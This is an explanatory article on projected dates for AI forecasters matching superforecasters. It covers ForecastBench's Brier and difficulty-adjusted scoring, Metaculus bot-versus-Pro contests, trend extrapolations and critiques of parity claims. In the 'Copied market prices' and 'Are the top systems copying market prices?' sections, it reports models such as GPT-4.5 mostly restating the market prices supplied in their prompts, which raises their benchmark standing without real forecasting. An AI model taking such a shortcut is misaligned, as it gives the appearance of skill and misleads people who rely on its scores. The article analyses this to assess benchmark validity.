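# When will AI match superforecasters? Projected dates from ForecastBench trends, Metaculus and Manifold

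## What does it mean for an AI to match superforecasters?

A superforecaster is someone with an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In these contests, people assign probabilities to future events, such as an election result, a ceasefire or next month's inflation, and organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The term comes from research by Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. Since 2024, researchers and forecasting platforms have tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast as accurately as superforecasters, and several have projected when they will. These dates are hard to interpret without knowing which humans the AI is compared with, what questions they answered, and how close the AI's accuracy must be to count as a match.

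A small group of proven forecasters is a harder standard for AI to match than a large ordinary crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets and polls as ways to pool human forecasts, testing each with a large ordinary crowd and a small elite one. Markets and polls did equally well, but the small elite crowds beat the large ones in both.

### The Brier score

ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the best-known projected dates, uses the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

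(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the mean across questions, and lower is better.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to an interest-rate cut that happens, 30% to a strike that doesn't, and 60% to a treaty signing that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.163. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so this forecaster did better than someone who knew nothing, despite the large error on the treaty.

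The rule also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse 0.30 by saying 100%. Nobody, however skilled, can expect better than 0.21 on such an event. Some questions are therefore harder to score well on than others, which causes problems discussed later.

### ForecastBench

Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* (2024), and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose members include Tetlock, runs it. Every question is about an event that has not happened when forecasts are submitted, so the answer cannot be in any model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system. The drawback is that the answers take months or longer to arrive.

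Half the questions are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data series such as conflict counts, economic statistics and share prices. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the 360 days up to 28 September. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from four sites where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from Manifold was "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Careful study of past data helps much more with the riots question than with the Mars question.

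Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger set out the current rules in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, their account of the benchmark's relaunch in October 2025. Each round, held every two weeks, has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. FRI averages the scores for each type, then averages the two results so that both types count equally. This gives each market forecast more weight, because forecasters predict outcomes at up to eight dates for a dataset question but only one for a market question. In the 2024 human comparison, 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts each made up half of the overall score, so a market forecast weighed about five and a half times as much as a dataset forecast.

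Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe how systems are entered and ranked in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. FRI draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due and publishes them at midnight UTC on the due date. Teams then have 24 hours to submit. A system joins the main ranking only after 50 days, because FRI found that it needs about that many days of data to estimate accuracy reliably, so even the newest results there are about seven weeks old.

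ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard ranks models as their makers release them, without tools, added context or market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search, fine-tuning, combining several models, and scaffolds, which are software that directs a model's research and pools its forecasts. Its entrants also receive the market price for each market question from ten days before the deadline. FRI mostly uses the Tournament leaderboard to compare AI with superforecasters, and it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*).

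The human baseline dates from July 2024, when Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters to forecast on a set of 200 questions. Each had nine days to answer 20 questions chosen at random from the set. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. Separately, 500 members of the public each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey. The researchers then compared the score of each group's median forecast with the scores of the LLMs available at the time.

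| Forecaster, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best LLM in the comparison, but superforecasters beat it by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Those scores are now out of date, though the superforecaster benchmark is still used. It is the median forecast of roughly eight superforecasters after discussion, which is very likely a higher bar than the accuracy of a typical superforecaster.

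### When people and models answer different questions

In 2024 the humans and the LLMs answered the same 200 questions, so comparing their plain averages was fair. That comparison is no longer fair for newer models. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that led the LLMs in October 2025, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did.

A raw Brier score therefore depends as much on the questions as on the forecaster. Whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month is an easy question, and a forecaster who says 98% and is right scores 0.0004. On whether a share price will rise tomorrow, hardly anyone can expect to do much better than 0.25. In tests on ForecastBench questions, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

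FRI's remedy is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = mean of (Brier score − question difficulty) + mean difficulty of the whole pool

The first mean is taken over the questions the forecaster answered. The last term is the same for every forecaster and only returns the result to the familiar scale.

For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Take a human and an AI who answer two questions each, with none in common:

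| | Forecast | Market price | Event happened? | Brier score | Difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, question 1 | 70% | 60% | yes | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Human, question 2 | 40% | 30% | yes | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| AI, question 3 | 20% | 10% | no | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| AI, question 4 | 10% | 20% | no | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

In this example, the AI has the better raw score, 0.025 to the human's 0.225. But the AI only matched the market on two easy questions, while the human beat it by 0.10 on two hard ones. Adding the mean difficulty of the four questions, 0.175, to each forecaster's difference from the market gives adjusted scores of 0.075 for the human and 0.175 for the AI, which puts the human ahead. For the real superforecasters, Dominus used FRI's data to recompute a raw score of 0.0830, against the market's 0.1003, on the 57 of their market questions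 that had resolved by August 2026, a difference of −0.0173.

Dataset questions have no market price. FRI estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, a regression that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. With Brier scores on the left-hand side, the equation that Vaticinus Research (2026) gives in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reads

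b(f,i) = μ + α(f) + γ(i) + ε(f,i)

where b(f,i) is forecaster f's Brier score on question i, μ is an overall average, α(f) measures the forecaster, γ(i) measures the question's difficulty, and ε(f,i) is noise. What makes it work is overlap. Say model A scores 0.10 on an early question and model B scores 0.06 on the same one. Later B scores 0.12 on a new question and model C scores 0.10 on that. A and C have identical raw scores and never met. But B beats A by 0.04, C beats B by 0.02, and so C is 0.06 better than A. (B's two scores also show that the later question was 0.06 harder.)

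FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted score's rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91, against 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But each link in the chain from 2024 carries some error, and the chain grows longer with every generation of models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a related objection, that the human comparison is partly extrapolated. The market adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. Dominus found that this isn't true of the average entrant, but correcting for it only changed the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

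In March 2026 FRI changed the way it presents all these scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight gives 100%, a constant 50% forecast gives 50%, and certainty in the wrong direction every time gives 0%. The superforecasters' adjusted score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best LLM score at the time, 0.103, became 67.9%. Neither figure is a share of questions answered correctly. Nobody changed places in the ranking, because the formula preserves order. (The announcement also said that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast always has the best expected score. A reader objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error.)

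Index values from different months are hard to compare. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The question pool had become harder, which changed the constant that FRI adds back.

### Bots against Pros on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the difficulty problem by asking bots and humans the same questions. Since July 2024, it has run tournaments for bots, each of which is an LLM plus any software its developer has built around it. The humans are a team of paid Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. Metaculus separately ranks LLMs without added software on a fixed prompt, as *FutureEval* (2026) describes.

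In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots faced 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the Pros' forecasts stayed hidden so that bots could not copy them. Metaculus used the other 198 questions to pick the bot team. With 173 bots, a few would score very well on any given 99 questions by luck alone. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024) proposed preselecting a single team to avoid this problem.

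On yes-or-no questions Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team and computes a head-to-head score. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, gives the formula for an event that happens:

100 × ln(bot median / Pro median)

If an event does not happen, the score uses the two probabilities of "no" instead. For example, if the bots forecast 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it does not. An average of zero is a tie, and a negative average means the bots did worse. The bots' first result was −11.3. Liptay compares this to about what a forecaster would score by randomly answering 28% or 72% on questions that are truly 50–50, against an opponent who always answers 50%.

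A match here would mean something different from a match on ForecastBench because the human forecasters are different, the newer tournaments include numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the bots have no market price to use.

### Three meanings of parity

Parity may mean that a trend line through AI scores is projected to cross the human score, even if no AI has matched humans yet. FRI's October 2025 trend line put the crossing in November 2026. By March 2026, the projected date had moved to March 2027 on Brier scores. Kučinskas and colleagues got May 2027 when they converted the same results to Brier Index values, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) uses a similar line to project that its single-prompt bots will match the Pros around June 2027.

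Parity may also mean that a statistical test cannot tell the two apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* used the word in this sense in July 2026, with a p-value of 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI. A weak test makes this kind of parity easy to reach. In the last quarter of 2024, the Metaculus bots scored −8.9, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.8 to 1.0. That difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, so by this standard the bots had already reached parity. They then lost the next two comparisons decisively, by 17.7 and 20.0 points. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warns against calling that a tie either, but it is much better evidence of closeness because the interval makes a gap of more than about five points unlikely.

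In the plainest sense, an AI matches superforecasters when it scores higher than they do. The Metaculus bot team had not done this by spring 2026. According to Dominus's reading of the leaderboard's history, Cassi's system first passed the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's market questions on 29 June 2026, and in August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. FRI's trend line from March had projected that AI would pass superforecasters on all questions combined almost a year later.

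## How was a parity date computed from benchmark trends?

Every projected date for parity on a benchmark comes from plotting AI scores against a quantity that grows over time, fitting a straight line, and extending it until it meets the human score. For ForecastBench, that quantity has been either the computation used to train each model or the model's release date. The resulting dates range from 2025 to 2034, largely because each line is fitted to so few models.

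### Training compute

Karger and colleagues made the first of these extrapolations in the paper that introduced the benchmark. They took LLMs' Brier scores on the 200 questions that the superforecasters had answered, and plotted them against the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training. The fitted line is

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(operations)

Each tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 0.028 lower (lower is better). The trend line reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.096 at about 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

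The 95% confidence interval for that threshold runs from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, almost a 900-fold range. The correlation between compute and Brier score was −0.67 and only just significant (p = 0.046). Those two figures imply a sample of about nine models.

Converting a compute threshold into a date also requires an assumption about how fast training runs grow. According to mid-2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest runs was growing 4.9-fold a year. The largest run at that point was for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. On that trend, the largest run reaches the central threshold in May 2025. The interval extends from February 2024, before the superforecasters had made their forecasts, to June 2028.

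The central date was too early, since the best LLM on ForecastBench still trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 in October 2025. The line also cannot account for better training methods, which can make a model more accurate without extra compute.

Karger and colleagues fitted a second line to ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was −0.68 (p = 0.003), and the line reached parity at a rating of 1406, with an interval from 1346 to 1633. A rating does reflect better training methods, because it measures what a model can do rather than what went into training it. Converting the parity rating into a date still requires a forecast of when models will reach it.

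### Release dates

Plotting scores against model release dates and extending the trend line to the superforecaster level gives a parity date directly. The usual practice is to fit the line only to models that beat every earlier model. On the ForecastBench leaderboard of 8 June 2025, that line reaches the superforecaster median on 19 December 2028. Counting only resolved questions moves the date to 5 May 2034.

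The two dates differ because the benchmark scored market questions that were still open by the squared distance between the forecast and the latest crowd forecast, so agreeing with the crowd counted as being accurate. Leaving those questions out changed the scores only modestly but moved the date by more than five years. Each line had just three points. The forecaster who drew the lines warned that they would surely be wildly off, and personally expected parity around mid-2026.

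### FRI's October 2025 projection

Four months later, Bastani and colleagues published the projection that became the standard reference. They used newer models and scores adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. They estimated that the best LLM score was improving by about 0.016 a year. Their trend line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The public's median forecast, which had ranked second on the leaderboard a year earlier, had dropped to 22nd.

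Starting from GPT-4.5's own score gives a different answer:

gap to superforecasters = 0.101 − 0.081 = 0.020

time to close it = 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years

February 2025 + 1.25 years = May 2026

That is six months earlier than FRI's date, because FRI's line does not pass through GPT-4.5. Extended back from November 2026 at 0.016 a year, the line is at about 0.1085 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 0.0075 better, which put it about half a year ahead of the trend. Counting from GPT-4.5 works only if later record-holders stay equally far ahead. The fitted line does not depend on this, and it is the safer choice because whichever model holds the record probably had some luck. GPT-4.5 also had help on the market questions, as explained below.

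The interval runs from 11 months before the central date to 14 months after it. This asymmetry is normal when a date depends on a gap divided by a rate of progress. For example, a gap of 0.020 closes in 15 months if progress is 0.016 a year, in 12 months if it is 0.020, and in 20 months if it is 0.012. Slowing progress by 0.004 a year therefore delays the date by five months, while speeding it up by the same amount brings the date forward by three.

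The human score is uncertain too. In 2024 Karger and colleagues put a 95% interval of 0.076 to 0.116 around the superforecasters' raw score of 0.096. Some of that width comes from chance in the selection of questions, which the difficulty adjustment partly removes. But if AI scores improve by 0.016 a year, every error of 0.005 in the human score moves the parity date by about four months.

### Why the overall date came after both of its parts

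FRI also fitted separate lines for the two types of question. On dataset questions, the best LLM scores were improving by 0.020 a year, and the projected parity date was June 2026 (95% interval November 2025 to April 2027). On market questions, they were improving by 0.015 a year, and the projected date was March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028).

The overall score is the average of the two types, so it at first seems that if AI catches up on both by June 2026, it must also have caught up on the average by then. Yet the projected date for the average is November.

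The answer is that no single model led on both. OpenAI's o3 was the best LLM on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 the best on market questions, while the overall line follows the best average that one model achieves. Some invented scores show the effect:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

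Here AI has matched the superforecasters on each type of question, but neither model has matched them overall. FRI's rates of progress fit this explanation, because the overall rate was 0.016, lower than the 0.0175 average of the rates for the two question types (0.020 and 0.015).

### Copied market prices

Another problem with the market date was that GPT-4.5 still led the market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

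Models typically score much higher on market questions when they can copy the market price, but still lower than the price itself. Dominus compared FRI's test runs with and without the price in the prompt, using data up to August 2026. The median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

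But a model that only copies the market price in its prompt cannot match the superforecasters. Dominus found that this ten-day-old price scored 0.084 on resolved questions, against 0.077 for the price on the due date, so copying does about 0.008 worse than the market. The superforecasters did 0.017 better than the market, so such a model would score about 0.025 worse than they did.

Copying the market price distorts a trend line in two ways. When a model starts copying, its accuracy jumps to roughly that of the price, which narrows the gap to the human score and moves the projected date earlier. After that, newer models can get much better at forecasting without setting a record, because they still do no better than a model that copies. This flattens the line and moves the date later. It isn't clear which effect was larger in October 2025, and the market interval, at almost four years, is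 too wide to help much.

On the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see market prices, the best market scores were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice the 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues considered this the better measure of progress on market questions. The faster improvement does not imply an earlier parity date, though, because models without the price start much further behind.

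(Using the price is not always mere copying. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, and if this differs a lot from the market, an LLM reviews it and may adjust it. That step improved its score by almost 0.01.)

### Does progress follow a straight line?

AI forecasts can't keep improving at the same rate forever. FRI's October trend line, extended past the superforecasters' score, reaches a Brier score of zero around the end of 2031, which would mean perfect foresight about events such as share price moves and riots. The parity date depends on whether progress slows before or after AI matches the superforecasters. They scored 0.081, so that score is possible, but their result doesn't show how much lower a score could go.

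Bastani and colleagues wrote that "the last mile might prove hardest". They also noted that superforecasters might improve, including by using LLMs, which would raise the level AI has to match.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists sceptical of near-term superintelligence, expect a slowdown for a more specific reason. They think that much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable and that trained humans are already close to the limit, so AI will not do meaningfully better than them at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with them on most things, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) he had not found a decisive refutation of this view. If they are right, AI scores should flatten out near the human score. The crossing date would then be especially hard to predict, because a tiny change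 in either of two almost parallel lines moves their crossing by years.

The projected parity date depends on the scale used, because progress that is linear in the Brier score is not linear in the Brier Index. Kučinskas and colleagues found that switching to the Brier Index delayed the date by two months, and the October scores give the same delay. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the Brier score improved by 0.030 in just under two years. At that rate, the remaining 0.020 takes 1.3 years, which gives June 2026. On the Brier Index, the same two models score 63.8 and 68.2, and the superforecasters score 71.5. The models gained 4.4 points in just under two years, so the remaining 3.3 points take about 1.5 years, which gives August 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues said they had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on one scale than on the other. Their intervals allow for error in fitting the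 line, but not for the possibility that progress isn't linear.

The trend line also hasn't measured the same thing throughout. The LLMs in the October 2025 results worked from basic prompts without access to news, and Bastani and colleagues expected better prompting, fine-tuning or live information to improve their scores. FRI then opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams, who used all of these. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported the first results. A preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20 tied with Cassi's system for the best AI score, at 0.102. xAI let its model search the web and the social network X and run Python code, and averaged eight forecasts per question.

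Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year before the Grok run, scored 0.117. The Grok run improved on that by 0.015, close to the October trend of 0.016 a year, so the trend had held up well so far. But some of the gain probably came from search and averaging, which a team can add only once, rather than from better models.

### How FRI's date moved

FRI revised its projection twice in the following five months.

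| Published | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall | 95% interval, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | June 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | | | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | | | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

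The January update did not change the overall date but moved the market date back by five months. The overall date was the latest of the three, as it had been in October.

Between January and March, the parity date based on Brier scores moved four months later, even though the same two AI systems led and still trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. The change must therefore have come from the fitted line. In March the gap was 2.7 points on the Brier Index, and the best score had risen by 2.4 points in the year to October 2025. At that rate, counting from the leading system's October run, AI would reach parity in late 2026, about half a year before FRI's fitted date of May 2027. GPT-4.5 had also been about half a year ahead of its trend line.

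None of these changes is large compared with intervals about two years wide. In October 2025, it would have been a mistake to treat "November 2026" as accurate to the month, and the move to 2027 was not good evidence that AI progress had slowed.

### Alexander's extrapolation from Metaculus

In early July 2026, shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity on ForecastBench, Alexander used Metaculus's fixed-prompt ranking to estimate how far the best AI systems were behind the Pros. That ranking leaves out systems with scaffolds. Metaculus had separately estimated that scaffolds were worth nine months of progress in the underlying models.

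Alexander extended the trend line to July 2026, then added nine months of progress to account for the scaffolds. This put the best AI systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, closing the 5-point gap would take five to six months, so parity would come around the end of 2026.

The parity date depends heavily on the estimated nine-month advantage from scaffolds. Without it, the same figures give LLMs about 23 points in July 2026 and parity in September 2027. Each extra month of advantage brings the date a month closer, and an advantage of 15 months would have meant that AI had already caught up. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

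By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised forecasting systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. These estimates imply that the specialised systems reached parity around the middle of 2026, at about the time he was still projecting that it was six months away. Results from the Metaculus tournament are slightly less favourable to AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team still trailed the Pros that summer, by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question.

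## Have AI systems drawn level, and does the evidence hold?

The best AI systems now score so close to top human forecasters that results from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't reliably separate them. But AI has not clearly beaten the humans on either. Superforecasters still topped ForecastBench's overall ranking when FRI announced likely parity in July 2026, and the Pros have outscored the bot team in all six Metaculus contests, though the last two were very close.

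### ForecastBench from January to July 2026

xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic were among the outside teams that entered the Tournament leaderboard after it opened in October 2025. By January 2026, Bastani and colleagues reported, outside entries from xAI and Cassi held second and third place, ahead of every model that FRI ran itself. Superforecasters were still first. Their lead was especially large on market questions, where Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* put their error about a third below that of the nearest AI.

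AI caught up on dataset questions first, in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Answering these questions well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits LLMs. On market questions, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index in April. Cassi passed them on 29 June with a new entry, Cassi-2026-05-10. That was exactly 50 days after the date in the entry's name, which matches FRI's waiting period. AI therefore probably took the lead because a better system joined the ranking, not because an existing one gradually improved.

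Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves information and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another LLM analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Cassi had kept this design since January but improved how the system gathers and organises information.

FRI also keeps a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions and that systems can join after about ten days. In July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters there. Until shortly before then, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. The 17 results are not independent confirmations, because the top three all came from one team, Torchcast, and FRI compares every entry with the same 2024 human score. If that score slightly understates superforecasters' accuracy, all 17 entries look better by comparison than they should.

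### What the p-values show

FRI tested whether the leading systems were less accurate than superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Each is the chance of a shortfall at least as large as the one observed if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so FRI could not rule out equal accuracy.

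That doesn't prove the systems are equally accurate. A p-value of 0.15 means that the AI trailed by about one standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the comparison. The 95% interval runs from roughly three standard errors behind to one ahead, so xAI's systems could be slightly better than superforecasters or a good deal worse. Cassi's interval runs from about 2.2 standard errors behind to 1.7 ahead. To show equality, FRI would have to choose a gap too small to matter and then show that the whole interval fits inside it. This is difficult because half of the superforecasters' overall score rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

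Cassi's lead on market questions could also easily be luck. In the August data from Dominus, Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better, a difference of 0.0047. The intervals around those two margins imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, Cassi would still lead by at least 0.0047 about a third of the time. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

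### The human score dates from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that FRI compares a July 2024 snapshot of humans with AI systems that keep improving. FRI acknowledges that the statistical link between the two grows less reliable over time.

On market questions, the link depends on markets being about as hard to beat in 2026 as they were in 2024. The method understates how good the new AI systems are if prices have become more accurate, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. The November 2026 US elections gave a rough check. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores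 are 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters' lead is 0.015 or 0.022, close to the 0.017 from 2024. But this is weak evidence, because Senate races on the same night tend to swing toward the same party and Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters.

Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024 by using AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, improved accuracy by 24–28%.

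Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters behind the human score worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The first claim is overstated, since the 2024 round included a discussion stage. AI systems also forecast each question on a fixed date, so the lack of updating doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it means ForecastBench cannot show whether humans or AI systems would be better at updating forecasts over months as news comes in, which is closer to what Good Judgment's clients pay for.

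Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment. It considers one of FRI's examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, to be in effect a dataset question. Many market questions also leave forecasters little room to show skill because the outcome already looks nearly certain. In Dominus's data, half of them had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

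### Lucky winners and crowd medians

With many AI systems competing, one may pass the human score by luck. In an FRI survey that Good Judgment quotes, a respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Suppose 20 systems are slightly worse than superforecasters, and each has a 10% chance of scoring higher by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, so they tend to get lucky together.

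Luck may have raised Cassi's score, but the company's bot also came sixth of 173 in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

Another objection is that the Forecasting Research Institute's test is too hard on AI. A reader of its October 2025 announcement pointed out that the test compared single LLMs with the median of a crowd, and proposed comparing one LLM with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. This objection is weaker now because the leading AI entries also pool several forecasts.

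### Are the top systems copying market prices?

Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that the top systems might just be restating market prices, as GPT-4.5 mostly did in 2025. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test covers one narrow subject with only eight scheduled decisions a year, so it is weak evidence about other systems or questions.

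Dominus's *The Copier Line*, published in August 2026, tested the charge on ForecastBench itself. It covers 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each one, Dominus calculated the average difference between its Brier score and the market's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much that average could vary by luck. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two stood out:

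| | Improvement on market's Brier score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

A system that only copied the market could not beat it, so copying alone is unlikely to explain Cassi's score. Cassi's system checks its forecasts against the market price, but superforecasters could do that too, because FRI showed them the price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

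Some other systems in the top 30 stay much closer to the market price. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts, and one called blue-turtle on 58%. Dominus cautions that this does not prove they copied it.

The headline finding, that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, is overstated. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-old price FRI had supplied. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than the supplied price, while 88% scored no better than the newer one.

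The finding that nobody beat the market is also weaker than it sounds, because the test could not have detected a single outstanding forecaster. Under the correction Dominus used, one such forecaster among 527 would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as beating the market, but the lowest p-value that 2,000 resamples can give is 0.0005. At least six forecasters would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to count.

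Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters don't need the correction because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. That argument works for the superforecasters, whose reputation predates the benchmark, but less well for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it led the same leaderboard on much of the same data. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

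*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* found that frontier models added almost no information to the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But the paper appeared on 13 June, about two weeks before Cassi's new entry joined the main ranking.

### The new superforecaster round

Giving superforecasters and current AI systems the same questions would best answer most of these objections. FRI said in July that it would run a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and a new format that asks for quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. Results for dataset questions could come within weeks of the round, but market questions can take much longer.

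Good Judgment expects another one-off round to only postpone the underlying problem. It would prefer a continuous contest in which humans and AI both update their forecasts on questions that public and private decision-makers propose.

### Metaculus's bots and Pros

Metaculus's contests, in which Pros and bots answer the same questions, already meet some of these requirements. The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score, which is negative when the Pros did better.

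| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

(Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring, doubled here to match the others. The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value.)

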